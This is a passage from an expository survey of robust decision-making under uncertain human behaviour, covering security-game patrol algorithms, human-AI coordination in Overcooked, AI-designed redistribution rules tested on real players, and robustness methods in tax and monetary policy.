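### COBRA and small mistakes

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) presents an algorithm for such near-ties called COBRA (Combined Observability and Rationality Assumption). It assumes the attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, and finds the patrol that gives the defender the best worst-case payoff across those targets. In the example, setting ε to 2.5 puts the guard at the terminal 66 per cent of the time. Attacking the terminal would then earn the attacker 2.5 points less than attacking the car park, so the defender can ignore that mistake and count on a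 payoff of −0.31. If ε is large enough, the plan becomes ordinary maxmin over all targets.

COBRA also allows for attackers who have seen few patrols. Psychologists find that people with little information tend to treat all possibilities as equally likely, and are slow to give up this assumption. The algorithm therefore assumes that the attacker perceives each patrol's probability as

α · (equal probability) + (1 − α) · (true probability),

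with α = 1 for someone who has seen nothing and α = 0 for someone who knows the plan exactly.

Pita and colleagues tested the algorithm on 218 people, who played 2,960 games in all. In each game, the player tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors, three of which had pirates on guard. Players saw no patrols, five patrols, 20 patrols or the exact probabilities. The games used four sets of payoffs.

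With the first set and the exact probabilities, the plan for a perfectly rational attacker should have given the defender 0.39. It gave −2.19, because only 12.5 per cent of the players chose a door at least as good for the defender as expected. A COBRA plan gave −0.33, and 95 per cent of the players chose as expected. It used α = 0.37, although players who know the exact probabilities should have an α of 0. Pita and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to reason about complicated patrols even when they have all the numbers.

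Whether this kind of robustness is worth having depends on the payoffs. Pita and colleagues built the first three payoff sets so that near-ties would hurt the defender, most severely in the first and least in the third. In the third set, the plan for a perfectly rational attacker significantly outperformed all the others when players knew the exact probabilities. A further COBRA plan with α = 0.5 then scored −1.35 on 40 new players, compared with −1.5 for the rational plan, but this is weaker evidence because the experimenters chose that α after the first versions had lost. The fourth set was zero-sum, so every mistake by the attacker helps the defender and there is no reason to guard against it.

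### MATCH and mistakes of any size

COBRA has a sharp cutoff. It ignores a mistake that costs the attacker slightly more than ε, however much damage it would do. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the cutoff with a sliding limit. Their algorithm, MATCH, maximizes a planned payoff γ, which can't exceed the defender's payoff when the attacker makes the best choice, subject to

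γ − D(j) ≤ β · (A(best) − A(j)) for every target j that is not always guarded.

The left side is how far the defender falls short of the planned payoff if the attacker picks j by mistake, and the bracket on the right is how much the attacker loses by that mistake. With β = 1, the defender's shortfall is never larger than the attacker's loss. Setting β to 0 gives the same guarantee as maxmin, and a very large β gives the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

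Moving D(j) to the other side shows that the defender is preparing for an opponent who maximizes β times their own payoff, minus the defender's payoff. The adversarial taxpayers in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had the same mixed motive. The multiplier k in that experiment corresponds to β, except that k changed during training.

The next table applies these methods to the car park and terminal. It includes a plan for a quantal-response attacker, who chooses better targets more often than worse ones. Security researchers describe such attackers by their precision, the reciprocal of the noise parameter λ used earlier, so a higher precision means fewer mistakes.

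| Plan | Time at the terminal | Defender's payoff if the car park is attacked | Defender's payoff if the terminal is attacked | Attacker's loss from choosing the terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational attacker | 50% | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 64% | −0.29 | −2.57 | 2.29 |
| COBRA, ε = 2.5 | 66% | −0.31 | −2.44 | 2.5 |
| Quantal response, precision 0.76 | 71% | −0.42 | −1.88 | 3.4 |
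| Maxmin | 83% | −0.67 | −0.67 | 5.33 |

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal-response plan, the best design in earlier experiments. They recruited 363 people on Mechanical Turk, who played 8,823 games with eight gates and three guards under 104 sets of payoffs. Players saw both sides' payoffs and the probability of a guard at every gate, and earned or lost 15 cents a point in the games drawn for payment. On 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better on 42, the quantal-response plan on six, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. They used β = 1 throughout, without tuning it.

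The quantal-response plan lost mainly because its model of people was poor. In 83 of the 100 cases, a statistical test rejected the model's predictions of how often players would choose each gate. A defender who trusts such a model barely guards the gates that the model wrongly predicts people will avoid.

To give the model a better chance, Pita and colleagues then took 15 of the 42 cases that MATCH had won, estimated a separate precision for each from the earlier choices, and tested both plans again with 41 people. MATCH won eight of these cases again and drew the other seven. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a precision measured in one setting is a poor guide to the precision in another. Because all 15 cases came from MATCH's earlier wins, the rerun can't show how often a re-estimated model would win in general.

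### A better model of the attacker

A year later, a group that included two of the same researchers reversed the result. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the noisy choice of quantal response but dropped the assumption that people calculate expected payoffs. In their model, subjective utility quantal response, an attacker judges target j by

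S(j) = w₁ · x(j) + w₂ · reward + w₃ · penalty,

which takes the place of expected utility in the softmax formula, with λ set to 1. The fitted weights were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15.

Adding a probability to a reward makes little sense as a calculation, but it may describe a rough rule of thumb. With these weights, ten percentage points of extra coverage cut the odds of an attack on a target by about 63 per cent, whatever the stakes. Under ordinary quantal response with a precision of 0.76, the same increase would cut the odds by 53 per cent if the attacker stood to win or lose 5 points, and by only 14 per cent if the stake were 1 point.

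Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to ten games played by 33 people, about 330 choices in total. On 100 other sets of payoffs, the model's predictions passed the statistical test 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response. Adding two more weights, for the defender's reward and penalty, lowered the model's pass rate to 44 per cent.

They then compared the plan based on this model with MATCH. The experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. Each row below covers 22 sets of payoffs.

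| Attackers | Targets | Source of the weights | Fitted plan better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 8 | the first 33 players | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| 27 intelligence experts | 8 | the first 33 players | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 24 | the first 33 players | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 24 | 388 data points from the 24-target game | 11 | 10 | 1 |

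The experts were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. They played somewhat more rationally than the Turk workers, with an estimated precision of 0.91 compared with 0.77. They were still far from perfectly rational, since the fitted plan beat the plan for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 cases, and did so significantly in 19.

The fitted plan's lead over MATCH shrank when the people or the game differed from those used to fit it, and recovered once the weights came from the new game. The fitted plan never fell behind MATCH overall, but many of its leads were small. In the first row's experiment, it had the higher average in 16 cases, eight of them by at most 0.4 points in a game with payoffs between −10 and 10.

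Another comparison in the same study suggests that knowledge of how people behave mattered more than the choice between robust planning and prediction. Nguyen and colleagues built an improved MATCH that measured the attacker's mistakes with the fitted formula S and used the fitted model to choose β. Against this version, the fitted plan won five cases, lost three and drew 14, so it lost most of its earlier advantage even though the improved MATCH still planned for mistakes instead of predicting them. A robust plan also depends on a measure of how large each mistake is, and the original MATCH used a poor one.

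### Several kinds of attacker

A single set of weights treats all attackers as alike. A defender can instead fit several types of attacker, then either average over them or plan for the type that would do the most harm. *Addressing Scalability and Robustness in Security Games with Multiple Boundedly Rational Adversaries* (Brown, Haskell and Tambe, 2014) presents an algorithm for planning against the most harmful type, called MIDAS (MaxImin Defense Against SUQR, where SUQR is the fitted model above).

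Suppose the defender of the car park and terminal has identified a careful type of attacker, with a precision of 2, and a careless type, with a precision of 0.2. Planning for the worse of the two puts the guard at the terminal 83 per cent of the time. This is nearly ideal against the careless type, with a regret of 0.04, but the regret against the careful type is 0.37. Minimax regret would instead put the guard at the terminal about 75 per cent of the time, which makes both regrets about 0.20.

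Other researchers have tried to avoid fitted types. In *Monotonic Maximin*, Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues objected that a plan tuned to one behavioural model guarantees nothing if that model is wrong. They assumed only that attackers are at least as likely to choose a better target as a worse one, and planned for the worst behaviour consistent with that assumption. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe dealt with attackers who dislike risk to an unknown degree, which earlier methods had left out.

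Fitting types is hardest at the start, when there is little evidence about any of them. Kar, Fang and colleagues studied this in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), using a poaching game on Mechanical Turk. Players placed a snare in one of 25 cells of a park, nine of which had rangers. The same people played five rounds over several weeks. Because there were no data for the first round, the rangers started with a maxmin patrol, and after each round the program refitted its model and changed the patrols. On average, 38 people finished all five rounds of each experiment.

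The fit to the first round's 48 players gave coverage a weight of +2.88, which implied that poachers were attracted to rangers, although the players had avoided the most heavily guarded cells. A likely reason is that a maxmin patrol puts more rangers where there are more animals, so a preference for animals can look like a preference for rangers. Nguyen and colleagues had used fewer people but had given them ten combinations of payoffs and patrols instead of one. Kar and colleagues conclude that the problem was the narrow range of situations the players had faced, not the amount of data.

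The mistake would have made patrols predictable. Kar and colleagues prove that if the weight on coverage is positive, the best patrol according to the model always guards the same places, and poachers would soon learn to go elsewhere. Planning for the worst of several fitted attacker types might not help, because the same narrow data could distort all of them.

The new model, SHARP, treats a player's perceived probability of meeting a ranger as a curved function of the actual probability, not a straight line. It also accounts for whether the player's earlier attacks succeeded, and gives less weight to evidence from players who have seen little of the possible range of targets. SHARP did better than the existing models in every round, by the most in the early rounds. Of the existing models, the simpler ones designed for a single round did better than newer ones designed for repeated play.

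### Evidence from the field

These patrol plans have been used in the field more than they have been tested there. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park tried out patrols from PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) in April 2014, but PAWS averaged over fitted types of poacher, so the trial did not test worst-case planning. The US Coast Guard has used MIDAS, which does plan for the worst case, to protect fisheries, but that doesn't show that MIDAS's plans prevent more illegal fishing than others would. To find out, the Coast Guard would have to run robust and ordinary patrols in comparable waters and count the violations in each.

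Recent work has moved towards computer networks, where defenders set up decoys to mislead intruders. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) uses quantal response there to guard against a wrong model of the attacker, so the noise itself makes the defence more robust. It still takes the precision parameter from experiments on physical security, and leaves estimating it from real intrusions to future work. This is a serious weakness, because the estimates varied so much between sets of payoffs in Pita and colleagues' games.

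### From attackers to taxpayers

Zhao and colleagues took their approach to uncertain behaviour partly from COBRA and MATCH. The central idea, that one side's small mistake can greatly harm the other, also applies to taxes. Suppose earning an income of y takes effort that the taxpayer values at y²/2, and the tax rate is t. The taxpayer does best by earning y = 1 − t, and revenue peaks at 0.25 when the rate is 50 per cent. At that rate, a taxpayer who earns 0.1 less than the best amount loses only 0.005, but the government loses 0.05.

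MATCH would lower the rate. If the taxpayer earns d less than the best amount, the taxpayer loses d²/2 and revenue falls by t·d. With β = 1, the planned revenue γ can be at most

t(1 − t) − t·d + d²/2

for every d. This is smallest at d = t, which leaves t(1 − t) − t²/2, and the best rate is then one third. Revenue from a taxpayer who chooses perfectly would be 0.222, so the price of robustness is 11 per cent of revenue. If the taxpayer earned a third of a unit too little, the government would collect 0.111 instead of the 0.083 it would get at a rate of 50 per cent.

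Other parts of the security research transfer less well. An attacker and a defender mostly want opposite things, so many of the attacker's mistakes help the defender. But when someone works too little by mistake, a government that cares about its citizens' welfare counts both the missing revenue and the person's own loss. The old objection that maxmin assumes an opponent where there is none also applies more to taxpayers than to terrorists.

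The number of people involved also matters. A single attack on the wrong target can be a disaster, whereas the mistakes of a million taxpayers matter mostly when they are shared, as when a confusing form misleads everyone in the same direction. Taxpayers also affect one another through prices and wages, so a planner can't check their possible responses one at a time, as a defender can when an attacker has eight gates to choose from.

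Most of a tax authority's records come from a few similar tax schedules, so a model fitted to them could go badly wrong, even though the authority has far more data than any of these experimenters. This happened in Kar and colleagues' experiment when all the players in the data had faced nearly the same policy.

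## Game agents and redistribution rules tested on real players

The patrol experiments tested plans calculated from a formula for human choice. Two other lines of research trained systems on artificial people and then tested them with real people. One trained agents for a cooking game with varied artificial partners, and the other designed rules for sharing money using close imitations of human players.

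### Why agents trained on themselves fail with people

Self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing copies of itself, has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argue that self-play works in such games because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. In one of their examples, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. When the two players share a score, a mistake hurts both. In their cooperative example, the agent aims for 8 points but gets 1 when the human makes the wrong move.

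They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a joint reward of 20 points. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves but developed rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on their partner walking in one direction and kept colliding with human partners until the human gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one, and waited beside it while the human filled the other.

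Carroll and colleagues then recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to copy the players' moves (behavioural cloning). They trained a new agent to work with this clone. In a trial with 60 people on Mechanical Turk, the new agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent. It also outscored an agent from a population trained together, in which copies of the best members repeatedly replaced the worst.

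The advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the clone couldn't do. A simulation with simulated people who don't adapt can therefore make a policy look worse than it is, if real people would compensate for its faults.

They also considered whether the clone had helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but proposed training agents with many human models at once. None would have to be accurate, as long as together they covered what people might do.

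### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried variety without any human models. Their method, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. The program trains 32 agents separately by self-play. Each starts from different random settings, so they develop different habits.
2. It keeps three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained (scoring about half as much as the finished agent) and fully trained.
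3. It freezes all 96 versions and trains a new agent with them, drawing partners at random.

The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them, and its memory lets it do so during a game. This is in effect domain randomization over partners, with each weighted equally.

Strouse and colleagues then varied the training partners and counted the soups each agent delivered per game with three kinds of test partner. The kitchens were similar to those in the earlier study, but the agents made tomato soup.

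| Training partners | With a cloned human | With varied artificial agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three versions, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

The cloned human is the fairest test, because the other two groups resemble the training partners. Removing the untrained and half-trained versions of the training partners cut deliveries with the clone by more than half. Varying the design of the partners' networks helped only when those versions were left out.

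The kind of variety among training partners mattered much more than their number. After training with all three versions of four agents, the new agent delivered 8.4 soups with the clone, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 fully trained agents. Training with more than 32 agents did not noticeably increase deliveries.

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method and earned 10 cents per soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to between three and four soups a game. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model that imitated human play. They also did much better than teams whose agent had trained only with fully trained partners.

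After every two games, participants said which partner they preferred. They favoured the fictitious co-play agent over all the others. The abstract calls this a "strong subjective preference", but the preference over the agent trained with a clone was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Weak training partners helped partly because people spent much of the game standing still. Fully trained agents rarely do this, so an agent trained only with them doesn't learn how to react. A tax planner trained only on well-practised taxpayers could have the same weakness, because its training would include no economy in which many people are still working out what to do.

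The trial doesn't show that variety is generally better than a fitted model, because Strouse and colleagues trained the rival agent with a single clone and recorded only five human games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues. They suggest combining the two approaches and cite Knott and colleagues, who found that training with several cloned humans made agents more robust with unfamiliar artificial partners.

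### Later work on Overcooked

Training on partners of different skill is still common. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) builds a population of 16 partners that includes half-trained versions and rewards them for playing in different styles. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a trial in which 40 people played one-minute games. Agents trained with varied, suboptimal partners again worked well with people, although human-agent pairs generally scored lower than pairs of artificial agents.

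Overcooked may be a poor test of whether agents can handle human habits. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents fail with new partners largely because they meet situations they never saw in training. This supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. Half-trained partners may help mostly because they leave the kitchen in unusual states, such as with a soup abandoned on a counter, rather than because they behave like people. Using a revised version of the game, Gessler and colleagues also show that experience of every situation is not enough when a task requires players to agree on a way of working while they play.

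If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, varying the kitchens as well as the partners should help. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both. Its agents outperformed earlier methods when paired with models cloned from human play in the five original kitchens. The paper reports that they also did better with real people in the two kitchens where this was tested.

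Even complete success in Overcooked would leave a large gap between the game and public policy. Both cooks want the same thing, so the human has no reason to exploit the agent, whereas most taxpayers would prefer to pay less. The agent can also adjust to one partner from second to second, while a tax authority sets one schedule for millions of people.

### A redistribution rule fitted to human players

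*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) tested something closer to a policy designer, a program trained to divide the proceeds of a four-player investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player receives ten coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between two and ten. The players decide how many of their coins to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60 per cent. A rule then determines how much each player gets back.

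The researchers compared the learned rule with three standard ones. Suppose the rich player contributes five of ten coins, and each of the three poor players contributes both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
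| Liberal egalitarian | fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so players earn more by leaving others to contribute. The libertarian rule removes this problem but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule favours the poor, but in this example the rich player loses half of what they put in. In the experiments, rich players under this rule did not learn to contribute more as the game went on.

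To train their own rule, Koster and colleagues took four steps:

1. They used data from about 4,000 people in pilot games to train networks that predict a player's next contribution from the game so far. These networks serve as virtual players.
2. They gave the virtual players a voting formula. The more a player receives under one rule relative to their starting coins, the more likely they are to vote for it.
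3. A reinforcement learning program searched for the rule that would win the most votes from the virtual players against a rival rule.
4. New people played under the learned rule, and the researchers used their data to improve the virtual players and repeat the process.

This approach relies on making the virtual players accurate rather than deliberately varied. They respond to the game so far, so one network can imitate both generous and selfish people. The pilot games also used many different rules and coin distributions. This avoided the problem with Kar and colleagues' poaching model, which went wrong because its players had all faced almost the same patrol.

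In the final tests, players played ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted on which to use in a last paid block of four rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had no reason to vote strategically.

| Rival to the learned rule | Votes | Share for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
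| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. The vote between the two rules was close. When inequality was greatest, the learned rule got 47.4 per cent of the vote, which is not reliably different from a tie.

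The fourth row is the most useful for policy design, because the two rules differed only in the behavioural model used to train them. The rule trained on rational players paid out mainly to the three poor players, who had most of the votes. The rich player then quickly stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all four started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well. A designer who had tested only equal groups would therefore have missed the harm done by the wrong behavioural model.

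Koster and colleagues did not train a rule on a deliberately varied population, so their experiment can't show whether variety would have worked as well as imitation. Thousands of people also had to play under trial rules before the final test, and a government could not arrange that for a national income tax.

### A shared pool that can run out

The group's next experiment, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), removed two simplifications by letting resources carry over from round to round and giving the learned rule a memory. A pool starts with 200 units. In each round, the rule gives some to each of four players, who keep part and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, but the pool can never exceed 200 units and can't recover once it is empty.

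If the rule always shares the pool equally, players tend to keep too much and the pool collapses. If it shares in proportion to what each player last returned, anyone who returns nothing gets nothing from then on. In the first experiment, 60 per cent of games under the proportional rule lasted all 40 rounds, but none of them still had all four players taking part at the end.

The learned rule produced about 150 per cent more income for the players than the proportional one, and divided it more equally. It excluded players who kept everything, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Under the learned rule, 65 per cent of games lasted to the end, more than half of them with all four players.

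The researchers used what they had learned to write a simpler rule that mixes equal and proportional sharing. The weight on equal sharing is (R/200)^22, where R is the size of the pool. With 190 units in the pool, about a third of the allocation is shared equally, and with 150 units almost none is. Simulations with the virtual players correctly predicted that this rule would do about as well as the learned one, although the players' training data included no games played under it. This is good evidence for the fitted model, but the extrapolation was not very large because the data covered many fixed mixtures of the same two ways of sharing.

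After it was retrained on the new data, the learned rule produced slightly more income than the simple rule but divided it less equally. Players clearly preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described only the aim of the learned one.

The same researchers, with others, have since reviewed machine-designed auctions, taxes and redistribution rules in *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025).

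### Giving players time to learn the rule

A player who understood the learned rule for the pool might try to exploit it by keeping everything, waiting out a short exclusion, and then keeping the generous offer that follows. A single game of 40 rounds gives people little chance to discover this strategy.

Koster and colleagues partly addressed the problem by having 80 groups each play three games in a row, or about 80 rounds per group. Players' total income rose from the first game to the third under the learned rule and fell under the proportional one. If any players found a way to exploit the learned rule, it was not enough to reduce total income.

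But these players had much less opportunity and motive than real taxpayers. Each point was worth less than a penny, and in the 2022 experiment players earned at most £8 for a session of under half an hour. They were strangers in groups of four who couldn't talk, hire an adviser or leave for a group with a better rule. People who live under a tax for years can do all of these things, and can copy a trick as soon as one person finds it.

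## How wide the family should be and how to keep it plausible

The right policy can depend heavily on which models a designer includes in the family. In the flat-tax example, the government's advisers thought the elasticity e was either 0.2 or 1. Suppose another adviser argues that it could be 3. This figure has some support. Zheng and colleagues got the best taxes in their simulation with a value of around 3, and Bhandari and colleagues cite a similar estimate for very high earners in California, but neither figure describes ordinary taxpayers.

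| Criterion | Best rate if e is 0.2 or 1 | Best rate if e is 0.2, 1 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Minimax regret | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Averaging, equal weights | 0.705 | 0.65 |
| Averaging, 10 per cent weight on e = 3 | – | 0.70 |

If e is really 0.2, the new maxmin rate of 0.25 raises 0.236, about 59 per cent less than the 0.582 the government could have raised. With only two elasticities in the set, the shortfall was 25 per cent.

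The maxmin rate is always 1/(1 + E), where E is the highest elasticity in the set. The other elasticities and the probability of E don't affect it, so a government that uses maxmin determines its tax rate by choosing the highest elasticity to include.

With averaging, the weight on the new elasticity limits how far the tax rate moves, but averaging also gives less protection. At a rate of 0.65, the government would collect only about a quarter of the attainable revenue if e were 3. Whichever of these criteria it uses, the government needs a good reason for including or excluding that value.

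### Ranges estimated from data

The simplest way to limit the family is with a confidence interval, or its Bayesian counterpart, a range that contains most of the posterior probability. If tax records give an estimate of 0.6 for e with a standard error of 0.2, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 1. An elasticity of 3 is 12 standard errors above the estimate, so the designer leaves it out.

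For a simulator with many parameters, a designer can use the bootstrap, drawing a new dataset at random from the original records, with repeats allowed, and fitting the simulator to it. Repeating this many times produces an ensemble of fitted simulators whose spread reflects how much the estimates depend on which records happened to be available.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses ensembles of simulators to choose between learning algorithms. In its simplest test, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of two options with noisy rewards, and the designer decides how much it should explore using only 25 recorded rewards. Too little exploration does far more harm than too much. Averaging over the ensemble led to more exploration than relying on the single best-fitting simulator, and the losses were lower and varied less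 between trials.

Guo and colleagues show that averaging over an ensemble adds a correction to the score from the fitted simulator. The correction depends on how sharply the score curves as the parameters change. For the flat tax, it is approximately

½ s² · t(1−t)^e · (log(1−t))²,

where s is the standard deviation of the elasticity. With a mean of 0.6 and s = 0.4, which describes equal chances of 0.2 and 1, this raises the best rate from 0.625 to about 0.70. The exact average gives 0.705.

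These ranges cover only sampling error. Guo and colleagues assume that the data come from the same environment in which the algorithm will run, so their ensemble shrinks to a single simulator as the data grow. With a hundred times as many tax records, the interval for e would narrow to between 0.56 and 0.64. That precision would be misleading if the fitted model left out an important way people respond to taxes.

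Surveys of experts, such as the one by Lockwood and colleagues, can include possibilities missing from the records. But experts who have read the same studies may make the same mistakes, and they can express only the doubts that the questionnaire asks about. Surveys also combine badly with maxmin, because if the set includes every value that any respondent considers possible, one person who thinks e could conceivably be 3 determines the tax.

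### Models that are hard to tell apart

Hansen and colleagues give a precise definition of their set of hard-to-distinguish models around the nominal model q₀. It contains every model q that satisfies

E_q[ log(q/q₀) ] ≤ η,

where the average is taken as if q were true. The left side is the relative entropy that Bhandari and colleagues also used, and the set is called an entropy ball of radius η. In models that run over many periods, Hansen and colleagues give less weight to entropy in the distant future.

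To choose the radius, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, use the detection-error probability. A designer can calculate it in four steps:

1. Choose a trial radius and find the worst-case model within it.
2. Simulate many datasets from the nominal model, each as long as the real record, and count how often a likelihood-ratio test wrongly selects the worst-case model.
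3. Simulate datasets from the worst-case model and count how often the test wrongly selects the nominal one.
4. Average the two error rates.

An average of 50 per cent means the test does no better than a coin toss. If the average is close to zero, the existing data would almost certainly have exposed the difference, so the radius is too large.

Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, shows that some common models don't need the simulations. If the worst case shifts the mean of a normally distributed error by w standard deviations, and there are T independent observations, the detection-error probability is

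p = Φ(−w√T / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose a finance ministry has 25 years of quarterly data on the growth of taxable income (T = 100), and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The ministry worries that true growth is lower than its model predicts. The detection-error probability is 31 per cent for a shift of 0.1 points a quarter, 16 per cent for 0.2 points and 2 per cent for 0.4 points.

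If the ministry guards against every shift with a probability of at least 10 per cent, the largest shift it has to plan for is 0.26 points a quarter, or about one point a year. The relative entropy of this shift is w²/2, or 0.033 a quarter. A ministry with 100 years of data would have to plan for growth only half a point a year lower than expected.

The same calculation can show that a supposed fear is too large to be reasonable. Economists have tried to explain the high returns on risky assets by assuming that investors distrust their model of consumption growth. Using 235 quarters of American data, Okubo finds that one such explanation requires a shift of 0.245 standard deviations, which has a detection-error probability of 3 per cent. Investors with that much data could therefore have ruled out the feared model with considerable confidence.

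There is no agreed cutoff for how detectable a shift can be. With 200 observations, Anderson and colleagues describe shifts somewhat below 0.2 as hard to detect, and at 0.2 a statistical test would pick the wrong model 7.9 per cent of the time. They also find that a designer has to recalculate the size of the set for each nominal model, because the same robustness setting produces a worst case that is easier to detect when consumption growth is persistent.

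Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the test is simple. It compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand and uses a fixed amount of data. In Hansen and colleagues' continuous-time version, the alternative models can change the direction the economy moves on average, but not its volatility.

For policy design, a more serious problem is that the data may contain no evidence about the disputed behaviour. If the tax rate has been 30 per cent in every recorded year, elasticities of 0.2 and 3 can fit the records equally well, given suitable assumptions about what people would earn without the tax. The detection-error probability is then 50 per cent, so no cutoff excludes either value.

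### Doubt about the right part of the model

An entropy ball allows for errors anywhere in the model. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), in *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, tested whether a central bank does better by doubting a particular part. Their simulated bank makes the mistake that Sargent blamed for American inflation in the 1970s. In the simulated economy, inflation lowers unemployment only when people don't expect it. The bank doesn't know this, and fits a line to past data,

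unemployment = a + b · inflation,

with more weight on recent periods.

When the line slopes downwards, the bank raises inflation to reduce unemployment. People expect the higher inflation, so unemployment doesn't fall. Inflation climbs towards 5 per cent until a run of random shocks convinces the bank that there is no trade-off. The bank then cuts inflation to about zero, and eventually the cycle starts again.

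Tetlow and von zur Muehlen tested several ways for the bank to handle doubt about the line, running each for 4,000 periods with the same shocks. The loss combines the squares of unemployment and inflation, and is scaled in the table so that a bank that fully trusts its latest estimates has a loss of 1.

| How the bank handles doubt | Loss |
|---|---|
| Trusts its latest estimates | 1.00 |
| Bayesian, using the standard errors of a and b | 1.07 |
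| Bayesian, with the standard errors multiplied by 5 | 1.26 |
| Worst case for an error anywhere, moderate doubt | 1.64 |
| Worst case for an error anywhere, near-maximum doubt | 2.52 |
| Worst case for a and b within 0.2 standard errors | 1.10 |
| Worst case for a and b within 0.25 standard errors | 0.79 |
| Worst case for a and b within 1 standard error | 0.84 |
| Worst case for a and b within 3 standard errors | 0.97 |
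| Can commit to zero inflation (for comparison) | 0.77 |

The Bayesian bank treats changes in its estimates as random noise, but its own policy causes many of them, so allowing for noise doesn't solve the problem.

The bank that fears an error anywhere does worse because it expects extra unemployment from an unknown source, and tries harder to reduce it with inflation. Its target for inflation is

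−ab / (1 + b² − 1/μ),

where a lower μ means more doubt. With a = 10 and b = −1, a bank without doubts aims for 5 per cent inflation. At the moderate level of doubt in the table (μ = 1.1), the bank aims for 9.2 per cent. With much less doubt (μ = 6), the loss was only 3 per cent higher than with none, so a small amount of this protection is cheap, but it never improved the outcome.

The bank that is unsure of a and b, but assumes they lie within fixed bounds, can do much better. When inflation is positive, its worst case has the highest value of b, so inflation does little or nothing to lower unemployment. The bank therefore has less reason to create inflation.

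If the bounds are too narrow, inflation still gradually rises, and the bounds don't widen in response because the estimates look precise. Once the bounds are wide enough to prevent this, average inflation is zero, and widening them further only makes inflation more volatile.

These results come from a single sequence of shocks, so the sudden improvement between 0.2 and 0.25 standard errors might occur at a different width in another run. The comparison with the trusting bank is also imperfect, because the bounds are centred on the average of all past estimates, whereas the trusting bank uses its latest ones. Even with a width of zero, the bank with bounds has a loss of 1.22.

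Tetlow and von zur Muehlen conclude that a policymaker needs some idea of where the model is wrong. Their bank had an advantage because its bounds covered the coefficient that was misleading it. If it had put the bounds on something else, it might have done no better than the other banks that doubted their models.

### Parameters that don't belong together

If a designer limits each parameter separately, the set can include combinations of values that contradict the data. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that the worst case always lies at a corner of the set, where both coefficients are at their limits.

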